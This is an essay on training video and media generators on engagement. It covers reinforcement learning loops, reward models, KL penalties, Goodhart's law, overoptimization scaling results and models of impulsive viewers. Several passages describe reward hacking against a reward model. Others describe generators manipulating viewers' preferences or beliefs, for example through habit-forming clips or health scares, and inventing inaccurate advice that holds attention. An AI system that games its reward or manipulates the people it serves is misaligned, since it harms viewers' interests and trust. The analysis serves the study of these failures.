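# Training generative media on engagement: incentives, proxy drift and the evidence

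## From ranking media to generating it for engagement

Training generative media on engagement combines two technologies with separate histories, recommender systems and generative models. A recommender system selects and orders existing items for each user, and the feeds of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube depend on it. A generative model, or generator, produces new items. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, a survey by Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), defines it as a model that, given a collection of examples, can produce further items that look as if they came from the same source. Developers of an engagement-trained generator update its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the text, images, audio or video it produces raises measured or predicted engagement, such as clicks, viewing time or ratings.

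Engagement is recorded audience behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares, replies and return visits. Audience value is what viewers would, on reflection, endorse having watched or read, and logs do not record it. Companies therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot measure. Likes are an imperfect measure even of whether viewers liked a video, which is a separate question from whether they are glad they watched it. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) prompts a model to predict how a given user will respond to a given video. The prompt includes a reminder that people who like a video often do not press the like button. They may save or share it instead, and a warm comment may express politeness or sympathy more than interest in the video.

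### The training loop

A short-video app could get all its clips from one generator and use reinforcement learning to adapt that generator to its audience. In reinforcement learning, as Franceschelli and Musolesi describe it, an agent receives the current state of its environment, takes an action, and gets back a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and training aims to maximise the reward accumulated over time. In the app, the generator is the agent, a finished clip can count as one action, and the state is whatever the generator receives as input, such as a viewer's recent history of cooking videos and one film about old trams.

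The loop begins when the generator makes a clip by sampling at random from its policy. The same history can therefore produce a clip about a tram restoration one time and a soup recipe another. Without that variety, there would be no different clips to compare. The app then shows the clip, and the viewer watches it to the end or swipes it away after two seconds.

Next, software turns the response into a reward. Raw seconds would favour long clips, so engineers usually correct for length. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a short-video recommender does this. The system groups the videos in a user's history by duration, then scores each new viewing by where its playing time falls within the matching group. Watching fifteen seconds of a twenty-second clip earns a high score if the user normally leaves such clips after five. The developers chose playing time because it is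 the densest signal they have and correlates closely with total time spent in the app and a seven-day measure of user lifetime. OneRec-V2 only selects existing videos, but the same calculation would work for generated ones.

The training algorithm then updates the generator. Suppose the generator has made four clips for similar viewers, who watched 90, 50, 40 and 20 per cent of them respectively, an average of 50 per cent. The algorithm raises the probability of the choices that produced the first clip, leaves the probability of those behind the second about the same, and lowers it for the other two, most of all for the last. The updated policy generates the next clip, and the loop repeats.

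The update makes all of the first clip's features somewhat more likely, including those that had nothing to do with its success, so nobody has to know why it did well. The effects of the irrelevant features cancel out only over many clips. Ordinary neural network training requires a differentiable objective, one for which the software can calculate how a small change in the output would change the score. The software can't calculate this for a person deciding whether to swipe, but reinforcement learning doesn't require it and can use any reward that comes back as a number.

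In practice, engagement data arrives too rarely and too late. Most viewers never share or comment, and a return visit a week later follows hundreds of clips, any of which might have caused it. Developers may also want to score thousands of candidate clips that no one has seen. They therefore train a reward model to predict the score an output would earn, and use its predictions as the reward. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a personalised video generator and adds predicted engagement to the sparse record of real clicks, likes and purchases.

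Training pushes a generator towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including clips the model scores highly by mistake, a problem engineers call reward hacking. This was one reason OneRec's training changed between versions. The first version's reinforcement learning relied solely on a reward model, while the second added direct user feedback. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, direct feedback avoids reward hacking and saves computation but gives the developers few positive examples. It also leaves a problem that better prediction can't fix, because people may watch a clip without valuing it. Franceschelli and Musolesi list Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measures once people make it a target, among the limitations of training generators to maximise a quantity.

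The usual brake on all this is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the generator as it stood before engagement training, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new one favours clips that the original would seldom have made. If training reached the exact optimum of this expression, the result would be

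new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

If the original generator was equally likely to make two clips, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, the higher-scoring clip becomes about 1.2 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and more than seven times as likely when β is 0.1. A clip that the original generator would never have made still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

The penalty keeps the output recognisable and limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model. It does not correct a poorly chosen reward, since a stronger penalty only reduces how far the generator drifts, without changing the direction.

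### Four arrangements

Several practices combine AI with engagement data. They differ in who makes the items and in what the audience's response changes, so evidence about one practice may not apply to the others.

| Arrangement | Who makes the items | What the audience's response changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking human-made media | People | Which items each user sees |
| Ranking AI-made media | A generator, usually at a person's prompting | Which items each user sees |
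| Variant testing | People or a generator | Which of several versions stays in use |
| Engagement-trained generation | A generator | The generator's parameters, and so its later output |

OneRec-V2 belongs in the top row, although its developers use reinforcement learning and describe the model as generative. The term is misleading because "generative" recommenders, such as *HGenPush* (2026) for push notifications, choose among videos that already exist.

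Platforms can rank AI-made media with the systems they already have. On the Latent Space podcast episode *The Hyperstitions of Moloch*, Olivia Moore, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, described making clips with Veo 3, Google's video generator, and posting them on TikTok. Clips of cracking dragon eggs did not work. Slicing fruit did best, lava was reliably popular, and she moved on to squashed gold bars when those came into fashion. TikTok's software selected who saw the clips, while Moore chose what to make next. By her account, only she learned from the audience, and nothing suggests that viewers' responses altered Veo 3.

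Platforms use variant testing to do what Moore did by hand. The simplest form is the A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. A bandit algorithm wastes fewer showings on weak versions by shifting towards those that are doing well while the test is still running. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) applies one to the still image that advertises a video. For each candidate frame, the system keeps a running estimate of the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times the frame appears. A frame might start with a notional two clicks in ten showings. If it then gets 20 clicks in 100 real showings, the estimate is 22 out of 110, or 20 per cent. The starting values come from a model that scores visual quality, so that fewer showings go to poor frames. In platform-wide A/B experiments,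 the system produced statistically significant gains on the homepage over fixed default frames, with the videos themselves unchanged.

Variant testing can only choose among the versions it is given. Updating the generator has a wider effect, because what earned watch time in tram clips changes the model that will also make soup recipe clips. The technique is no longer speculative. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), a survey, lists methods for training video generators by reinforcement learning that date back to 2023. The rewards it describes are for consistent motion, plausible physics and fidelity to the user's request. To train on engagement instead, a developer would mainly need a different reward and access to an audience's responses, which the large video platforms already have.

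### The worry

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known statement of this worry in a post on X in June 2025, just after the release of Veo 3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* reproduces his argument at length. Until now, Karpathy wrote, platforms have had to get people to make videos, at some expense. Creators slowly learn what audiences like, and ranking algorithms learn which videos to show to whom, a combination he called "a very, very poor optimizer". A neural network produces generated video, so a company could optimise the video directly for engagement, advertising conversions or even the dilation of the viewer's pupils. He expected this to be far more powerful than anything so far, and doubted that people would like the "optimal" result.

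Karpathy's argument depends on the process being differentiable, but this is true only of the generator, not the viewer. A developer can run gradients through a reward model, which means optimising for a prediction of the viewer's response, or estimate them from real responses, which are noisy and slow to collect. How much stronger the new optimiser is therefore depends on how good the predictions are and how many responses the platform can gather. Karpathy said what he expected but did not measure it. The Algorithmic Bridge makes much larger claims, of twelve hours of viewing a day and media ten or a hundred times as addictive, also without data.

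Karpathy added that changing the parameters might be unnecessary, because repeatedly improving the prompts could be a strong enough optimiser on its own. In one forum writer's sketch of how this might work, an optimiser adjusts the generator's settings (colour saturation, cuteness, how much the content varies), an A/B test checks whether engagement rises, and the platform keeps each change that works before running the next test. The settings could also be opaque weights inside the model, in which case variant testing becomes engagement-trained generation. The writer extrapolates from YouTube thumbnails, where years of testing have favoured staring, open-mouthed faces, and imagines separate optimisers for ever smaller groups, down to the individual.

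An A/B test needs about 58,000 showings of each version to detect a rise in click-through rate from 10 to 10.5 per cent, with the customary 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect. No single viewer can provide that much data, so tailoring media to one person has to draw on other viewers' behaviour, through a reward model or something similar. A/B tests alone will mostly find what works on crowds.

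OpenAI raised the danger itself when it launched Sora, its app for AI-generated video, at the end of September 2025. (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the company later decided to close Sora, with app and web access due to end in April 2026.) In his launch blog post, *Sora 2*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". RL is reinforcement learning, and slop is a disparaging word for cheap AI-generated media made in bulk. OpenAI's own announcement, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new video generation tool Sora 2 is here*, listed "RL-sloptimized feeds" alongside addiction and isolation, and promised features to favour creation over consumption. Neither phrase makes clear whether reinforcement learning would rank the clips, leaving the generator unchanged, or train the generator itself. The first was much more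 likely in the near term for a new app full of users' own creations.

Altman set out four principles for Sora: optimise for long-term satisfaction, let users steer their feeds, put creation first, and help people reach their long-term goals. He proposed judging satisfaction by whether most users, looking back over six months, felt their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would withdraw the service.

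That is close to a definition of audience value, which makes it a better target than watch time. But it is a much worse training signal, because people answer only twice a year, after thousands of clips, and must compare their lives with how they would otherwise have gone. Day-to-day decisions about the feed therefore have to rely on a proxy.

### The hopeful case

Altman also predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of creativity, and there is a plausible economic argument for one. People make what they think is worth the cost, which has generally required an audience of some size. A beginner who wants a weekly half-hour show about the restoration of Lisbon's trams probably can't find one. *Fun With Veo 3 and Media Generation*, an essay from mid-2025, expects cheap generation to allow highly personalised work that could never find a wider audience. There was still little such work at the prices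 it reports, which were 21 dollars for a minute of silent video and 45 with sound, not counting failed attempts. A half-hour episode about trams with sound would have cost at least 1,350 dollars, and the argument depends on that price falling a long way.

Cheap tools have already let newcomers make media. Moore's example on Latent Space is Kim, a gorilla character at war with her zookeeper. Kim had about 300,000 followers on TikTok, and Moore guessed that her creator was not a professional filmmaker. But Kim is a popular hit, so she is little evidence about neglected tastes. The podcast's hosts argue more broadly that testing invented characters and products on an audience is an efficient way to discover what people want before anyone spends money making it. Their guests invest in companies that sell such tools, so the enthusiasm warrants some caution.

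The hopeful case also relies on engagement data. If the app makes a tram programme for one viewer and she watches it to the end, that is some of the best available evidence that the programme suited her, and a generator that ignored such evidence would serve her worse. The difficulty, according to *Fun With Veo 3 and Media Generation*, is getting selection to maximise the viewer's experience when the platform runs it for its own ends. Both camps assume that a generator can learn from its audience. They disagree about whether the rewards a platform has reason to use will still track what the audience values once the generator is trained to maximise them.

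## Theory: how engagement parts from what audiences want

Goodhart's law covers several failures with different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four kinds. In each, someone pursues a goal through an imperfect measure of it. Here the goal is audience value and the measure is engagement.

An editor who picks the most-watched of a hundred clips selects partly for quality and partly for anything else that increased viewing, such as a rainy weekend. The winner is probably good, but not as good as its watch time suggests. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random noise, and they call the effect unavoidable because any inexact measure contains some error to select for. It is also fairly mild, and *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of agents, describes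 it as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because ordinary statistical methods can adjust the winner's score downward.

Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes a proxy to values where nobody has checked its relationship to the goal. Among clips that people edited by hand, quick cutting may correlate with skill, and a reward model trained on those clips will favour it. A generator can then produce ten cuts a second, far more than any clip in the training data. The relationship can also change at extreme values. Viewers who watch an app for forty minutes a day may enjoy it more than those who watch for twenty, while many of those who watch for six hours do so because they can't sleep.

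A measure can also track a goal without causing it. Viewers comment on clips that move them, so comments are a fair sign of value. But if an app ends every clip by asking people to type their month of birth, comments multiply and the clips are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, and they include subtler cases. In one, the app removes most of the variation in a shared cause. Interest in trams makes people both watch tram clips for longer and value them more. If the app shows those clips only to enthusiasts, interest hardly varies, and the remaining differences in watch time depend more on things like clip length. In another, the app takes over a step between the goal and the measure. Good clips earn recommendations from friends, which bring views, but if the app sends the recommendations itself, views no longer track quality.

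Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, a producer who learns that a platform pays for completed views can make four-second clips that end before viewers swipe away, or buy views from a bot farm. A generator trained on engagement can fail without such a party, through reward hacking alone.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters here because noise alone makes engagement a disappointing guide to what audiences want, but not a harmful one.

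### Selecting from a pool

An invented example shows why. Suppose a clip's engagement is the sum of its value and its pull, where pull is whatever keeps people watching but doesn't leave them glad they watched. Value and pull are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, so the average clip scores zero on both. A ranker shows the most engaging clip in its pool. Because value and pull vary equally, each accounts for half of that clip's engagement on average.

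| Clips in the pool | Winner's expected engagement | Winner's expected value | Expected value if pull has a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

In the first three columns, half of the selection effort is wasted, but the audience still does better each time the pool grows. If pull varied more than value, a larger share would be wasted, though value would still rise.

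In the last column, only the distribution of pull is different. The chance that a clip's pull exceeds x is now 1/x² for any x above 1, so one clip in 100 has a pull above 10 and one in 10,000 has a pull above 100. Among ten clips, value still affects which one wins. Among a million, the winner typically has a pull of around 1,000, so whether its value is 2 or −2 hardly affects whether it wins. The winner's expected value falls back almost to that of a clip chosen at random.

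*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme results become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. If the error in a measure is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, ever stricter selection on the measure ends with items of only average value. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, ever stricter selection raises value without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome depends on how heavy the tail is. It distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. The table's last column illustrates only the weak law, since viewers end up no worse off than with random clips.

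Heavy tails can also make the usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model ineffective. Suppose a generator's clips have the heavy-tailed pull in the last column, which averages 2, and only one clip in 100 million has a pull above 10,000. A new version draws one clip in a thousand from that group and otherwise behaves as before. Average pull rises from 2 to about 22, while the divergence is only about 0.01. With normally distributed pull, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than about 0.14. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards have heavy tails, some policy achieves arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence. They do not show that training would find such a policy, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

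Whether this threatens real systems depends partly on how engineers score engagement. Share counts and view counts have no natural ceiling, and a few clips can collect most of the total. The percentage of a clip that someone watches can't exceed 100 (leaving aside repeat plays), and OneRec's score, which ranks each viewing against the user's own history, is also bounded. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded or light-tailed rewards prevent the catastrophic case, although squeezing a reward into a fixed range can introduce another error. For example, a score capped at 100 per cent rates a documentary that changed a viewer's life no higher than any other clip she watched to the end.

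### What happens when optimisation continues

The standard measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can train against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, producing 100,000 labels. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one, whose score they called gold.

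They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Under both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

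reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α is the rate at which quality first rises, β is how strongly overoptimisation reduces it, and both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

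Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did, and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

The selection example with normal noise can't produce this fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues also show with a formula that if the error were only independent normal noise, the gold score would have to keep rising with the score under optimisation. Heavy tails could explain the fall, but Kwa and colleagues later found little sign of them in two openly available reward models. The scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 answers from a chat model, and a search for extremely high-scoring text turned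 up only small gains. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that error and quality were not independent, so that whatever inflated an answer's score also tended to make the answer worse. They leave open that a better search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models differed from the ones they tested.

Selecting for engagement can fail when pull depends on value, even if both have light tails. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, restated here for media, value follows a standard normal distribution. Clips with values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed pull with a variance of 4, and all other clips have none. Pull averages zero at every level of value, so engagement looks like an unbiased measure. Yet the most engaging clips are those with middling value and enormous pull, so strict selection again brings average value back to zero.

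Applying these curves to engagement requires care because a generator's reward can differ from audience value in two ways. The reward model may mispredict engagement, and engagement may misrepresent value. If the reward model predicts watch time, recorded watch time corresponds to the gold score. A generator trained past the peak would lose watch time, an A/B test would reveal the loss, and the company would have a strong reason to correct it. If watch time kept rising while value fell, the same test would not reveal the problem.

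### Trading substance for hooks

A second invented example shows how that can happen with no noise at all. A clip divides its running time between substance, s, and hooks, h, such as teasers and cliffhangers, with s + h = 1. Both hold attention, but only substance has value, and each brings diminishing returns:

engagement = 2√h + √s

value = √s

A clip with s = 0.6 has an engagement of 2.04 and a value of 0.77. Engagement peaks at s = 0.2, where h is four times s and an extra moment of hooks adds as much engagement as an extra moment of substance. At that peak, engagement is 2.24 and value is 0.45. Going from s = 0.6 to s = 0.2 raises engagement by about 10 per cent and cuts value by about 42 per cent.

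Value falls faster and faster as s approaches the level that maximises engagement, so most of the loss comes near that point. Going from s = 0.6 to 0.5 raises engagement by 4 per cent and lowers value by 9 per cent. Going from 0.3 to 0.2 raises engagement by only 0.7 per cent and lowers value by another 18 per cent. Because the engagement curve is nearly flat around its peak, a platform that stopped a little short of it would lose almost no engagement.

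A ranker can't make this move by itself, because it can only choose among the clips people have uploaded. If those clips have s between 0.5 and 0.7, it shows the one at 0.5, which has a value of 0.71. A generator trained on the same measure goes down to 0.2. To give viewers as much value as the ranker does, its clips would have to be about 58 per cent better made, meaning that everything in the formulas is multiplied by 1.58.

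A generator may serve some viewers better than a ranker. In the selection example, the best of a million clips can be much better than the best of ten, and a generator can produce a million candidates for a subject that nobody has filmed. For a viewer who wants a series on Lisbon's trams, the pool contains almost nothing, so even a series full of hooks may be an improvement. A generator does worse than a ranker when the pool already holds good clips, when more engagement is available mainly by changing the mix, and when the generator can push the mix beyond anything in the pool. The ranker's advantage depends partly on what people happen to have uploaded, and it shrinks if creators learn to supply clips at 0.2 themselves.

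### What the reward leaves out

In that example, the optimum keeps some substance because engagement still rewards it a little. If the reward ignores a quality altogether, it gives the optimum no such reason to keep it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case, in which people care about a set of attributes of the world, a machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

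Their illustration is a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes may add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The best division gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. If the system's objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. In the researchers' simulation, which starts from a feed with high diversity and well-being, total utility at first improves, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

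Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns or takes increasing resources to produce. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

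Generators differ significantly from rankers in how far that fall can go. If viewers can't tell whether the health advice in a clip is true, its accuracy doesn't increase engagement. A ranker can make a feed only as inaccurate as the worst clips in its pool, but a generator can go further by inventing whatever advice holds attention best. The theorem doesn't imply that it will, because training favours a false claim only if it increases engagement, so accuracy may survive where it doesn't reduce engagement.

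A reward sometimes gives slight credit for a step towards the goal as well as credit for the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple world in which an agent can either collect a large reward at its final goal, then spend a very long time back in an ordinary state, or stay at an intermediate goal that has no value of its own. If each moment at the intermediate goal earns a twentieth of the final reward, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there forever. Similarly, browsing is a means to finding a film, but a system rewarded even slightly for each minute of browsing may score highest by preventing the viewer from ever finding one.

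Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, which are to hold steady the attributes the objective leaves out and to revise the objective as circumstances change. Under their assumptions, the two together lead to the best attainable outcome. But revision works only if the system changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can react. Altman's six-month test for Sora would be too slow if the system it governs retrains every day.

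### Viewers who disagree with themselves

So far, this section has treated value and engagement as properties of clips. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, trace the gap between the two to the viewer. They compare a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform likewise wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

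Kleinberg and colleagues model a viewer as having two selves, and they treat the reflective self's preferences as her real ones. The impulsive self, system 1, reacts to the current clip. If the clip appeals to it, she goes on to the next one without thinking. If not, the reflective self, system 2, considers whether staying is worthwhile.

Three quantities describe the clips. Their average value to the reflective self is v. After each clip, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, which the researchers call span. The impulsive self carries her on to the next clip with probability p, which they call moreishness. Watching also costs her W per clip, the worth of whatever else she could have done with the time. As long as she chooses to visit at all, her expected session length and net benefit are

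session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the clips she wanted, and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is 1, v is 1.2 and q is 0.9. She wants ten clips on average and gains 0.2 from each. If p is zero, she watches ten and her net benefit is 2. If p is one half, she watches eleven and her net benefit falls to 1. If p is two thirds, she watches twelve and her net benefit is zero. If p is any higher, her reflective self foresees a loss and stops opening the app.

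The platform sees engagement grow steadily until users suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the clips that maximise session length leave the viewer with a net benefit of exactly zero. The result also holds in an example where more moreish clips are also more valuable. In that example, utility and engagement rise together at first and diverge later, so appealing to impulse isn't always bad for the viewer.

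The most engaging clips can differ from the most beneficial ones for only two reasons. One is moreishness, and the other is that the more engaging clips take longer to satisfy the viewer and are worth less per clip. For example, a repair guide spread over ten videos worth 1.2 each gives a net benefit of 2, whereas one that takes two videos worth 3 each gives 4. The ten-part guide still produces sessions five times as long, even if the viewer never acts on impulse.

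The model is deliberately simple. Clips are independent draws from an unchanging supply, the viewer correctly foresees what a visit will be worth, and her tastes never change. In one respect, the model fits a generator better than the feeds it describes. The researchers remark that imagining a host who can bioengineer crisps for maximum consumption begins to stretch their comparison, although a platform comes close when it chooses from a vast amount of existing content. A platform with an engagement-trained generator would fit the comparison more closely, because it would make the content itself.

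### What it takes to steer

A viewer who understands this might try to improve her recommendations by refusing the ones that tempt her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how patient the viewer must be for this to work. In the model, the viewer's reflective self decides whether to watch a recommendation, and her impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm maximises viewing time and infers what kind of viewer she is from what she accepts and refuses.

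He concentrates on two types of item. Tempting items hold everyone for longer than the other type. Some viewers also find them more rewarding, but others, like a listener who wants calm music while working, would gain more from the less tempting items. If such a viewer accepts everything, the algorithm will keep recommending tempting items. If these hold her twice as long, she must refuse more than half of them before calmer ones hold her longer on average. Whenever she refuses one, she misses whatever enjoyment it offered.

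Where enough viewers share her interests, she can steer without unusual foresight. Where others pull the algorithm towards temptation, the effort pays only if she looks further ahead than a critical horizon, measured in recommendations:

critical horizon = reward of better item ÷ (reward of better item − reward of tempting item)

If the better item is worth 1 to a viewer and the tempting one 0.8, she must look more than five recommendations ahead for turning down the tempting one to be worthwhile. If the tempting one is worth 0.95, she must look more than twenty ahead. A viewer with a shorter horizon will judge it best to accept everything, and the algorithm ends up steering her.

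A button for signalling disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. In the first case, where tempting items hold the viewer twice as long, adding a button with a nuisance of 0.1 per press lowers the critical horizon from 5 to 3.5. The button lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without giving up every tempting item. Shirali assumes that viewers know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies, so steering a real algorithm is probably harder than his figures suggest.

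His catalogue is also fixed, whereas a generator can make new clips. It could learn to make ones that are nearly as rewarding as what the viewer really wants but much harder to leave. Each clip would do her little harm, but because the difference in reward is small, she would need a longer horizon for objecting to be worthwhile, and it might never be.

### The case for trusting what people do

The defence of engagement rests on revealed preference, the economists' principle that people's choices show what they want. In its strongest form, it allows that some swipes are unwise, but holds that watching a clip is still a meaningful choice because the viewer could have spent the time on something else. Platforms observe billions of such choices, while surveys reach far fewer people, who may describe the viewing habits they wish they had. Anyone who overrules behaviour must explain whose judgement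 replaces it. Viewers who get nothing from an app can also leave. Finally, engagement can serve viewers well even when it is a very noisy measure, as the first three columns of the table show.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports the defenders of maximising engagement. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per clip, maximising engagement gives viewers nearly the greatest benefit available. In the earlier example, where the best available net benefit was 2, the viewer loses at most 0.26 of that 2 if p never exceeds 0.05 and value stays within 0.01 of 1.2. But if value varies by 0.1 either way, the loss the theorem allows exceeds the whole benefit, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The defence is therefore strongest for a catalogue of fairly uniform, unmoreish material, such as recordings of chamber music, whereas training a generator on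 engagement rewards it for finding material outside those limits.

Viewers' freedom to leave protects them less than it seems to. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewers leave only when their net benefit would fall below zero, so a platform can keep them while taking away nearly everything they would have gained. Better alternatives give viewers more protection. In the earlier example, if the value of the viewer's time elsewhere rises from 1 to 1.1, she will put up with only 0.9 unwanted clips per visit instead of 2. But leaving can't reveal a preference about something she never perceives, such as whether the health advice was true.

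Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a viewer's reflective judgement is the one that counts, but a defender of engagement metrics may fairly ask why an evening of silly videos should need reflective approval. Viewers' behaviour can partly answer this. If they switch on break reminders, or stop watching as soon as one appears, they are acting against their own impulse to continue. If average sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become harder to stop watching and less valuable. Like watch time, this evidence comes from people's own choices, but from choices they made after a chance to think. Deciding to open an app or renew a subscription is better evidence of value than failing to swipe away, at least as long as the app hasn't changed the viewer's habits, but such decisions provide much less data than watch time.

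## Theory and simulation: when changing the audience raises the reward

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a viewer's tastes never change, so in their model a platform can keep the viewer watching longer only by changing the clips. Real tastes shift, partly because of what people watch, so a system rewarded over time can also increase its reward by changing the viewer. An influence incentive is the extra reward a system can get by changing its users' habits, beliefs or preferences. Nobody has to intend the change, because a training algorithm that credits each clip with the rewards that follow it will favour any clip that raises later rewards, whether the clip pleased viewers or altered what they want.

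Suppose an app can show two kinds of clip. An ordinary clip earns a reward of 0.5 each time and leaves the viewer as she was. A habit-forming clip earns only 0.3, but makes every later step worth 0.7. It might be a slow introduction to tram restoration that turns her into an enthusiast, or a health scare that leaves her anxious for more health clips. Reinforcement learning usually weights future rewards by a discount factor, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward one step ahead counts for γ times its value, a reward two steps ahead for γ² times its value, and so on. Over an endless series of steps, the two choices are worth

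ordinary clips only: 0.5 ÷ (1 − γ)

habit-forming clip first: 0.3 + 0.7γ ÷ (1 − γ)

Multiplying both values by 1 − γ gives 0.5 for the other clip and 0.3 + 0.4γ for the habit-forming one, so the habit-forming clip has the higher value whenever γ is above 0.5. When γ is 0.9, it is worth 6.6 and the other clip is worth 5. A learner that counts only the immediate reward has a γ of zero, so it compares 0.3 with 0.5, and the habit-forming clip's later effect never influences its choice.

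More generally, if influencing the audience lowers the reward by c now and raises it by g at every later step, it increases the total discounted reward when the discount factor γ exceeds c ÷ (c + g). In the example, c and g are both 0.2, so the threshold is 0.5.

### What a shorter horizon removes

Rewarding the system only for the present step doesn't remove every incentive to influence the audience, because some influence raises the reward immediately. Suppose a clickbait clip yields a reward of 0.6 now but disappoints the viewer, so that every later step yields 0.4. A learner with γ = 0 picks it over the ordinary clip, while one with γ above 0.5 avoids it.

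Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a similar clickbait example to reconcile conflicting claims in earlier papers about whether short horizons are safer. A longer horizon lets a system learn kinds of influence that take many steps, and it gives delayed gains time to outweigh an early loss of reward. It also lets delayed harm count against the clip that caused it, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But this helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward, and a health scare that keeps someone watching for years doesn't lower it over any horizon.

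Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a viewer whose preferences can change once, permanently. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximizes total reward will cause the change if its planning horizon is long enough. Any reward lost at first affects only how long that horizon must be.

### Selection can undo short-sightedness

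Setting γ to zero may not make a system short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem with deliberately tiny tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which for a recommender include its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner does not act on it.

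Their main test is a repeated game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −0.5. A learner that values only the current round should defect. Cooperation is equivalent to showing a habit-forming clip, and the researchers counted it as a failure.

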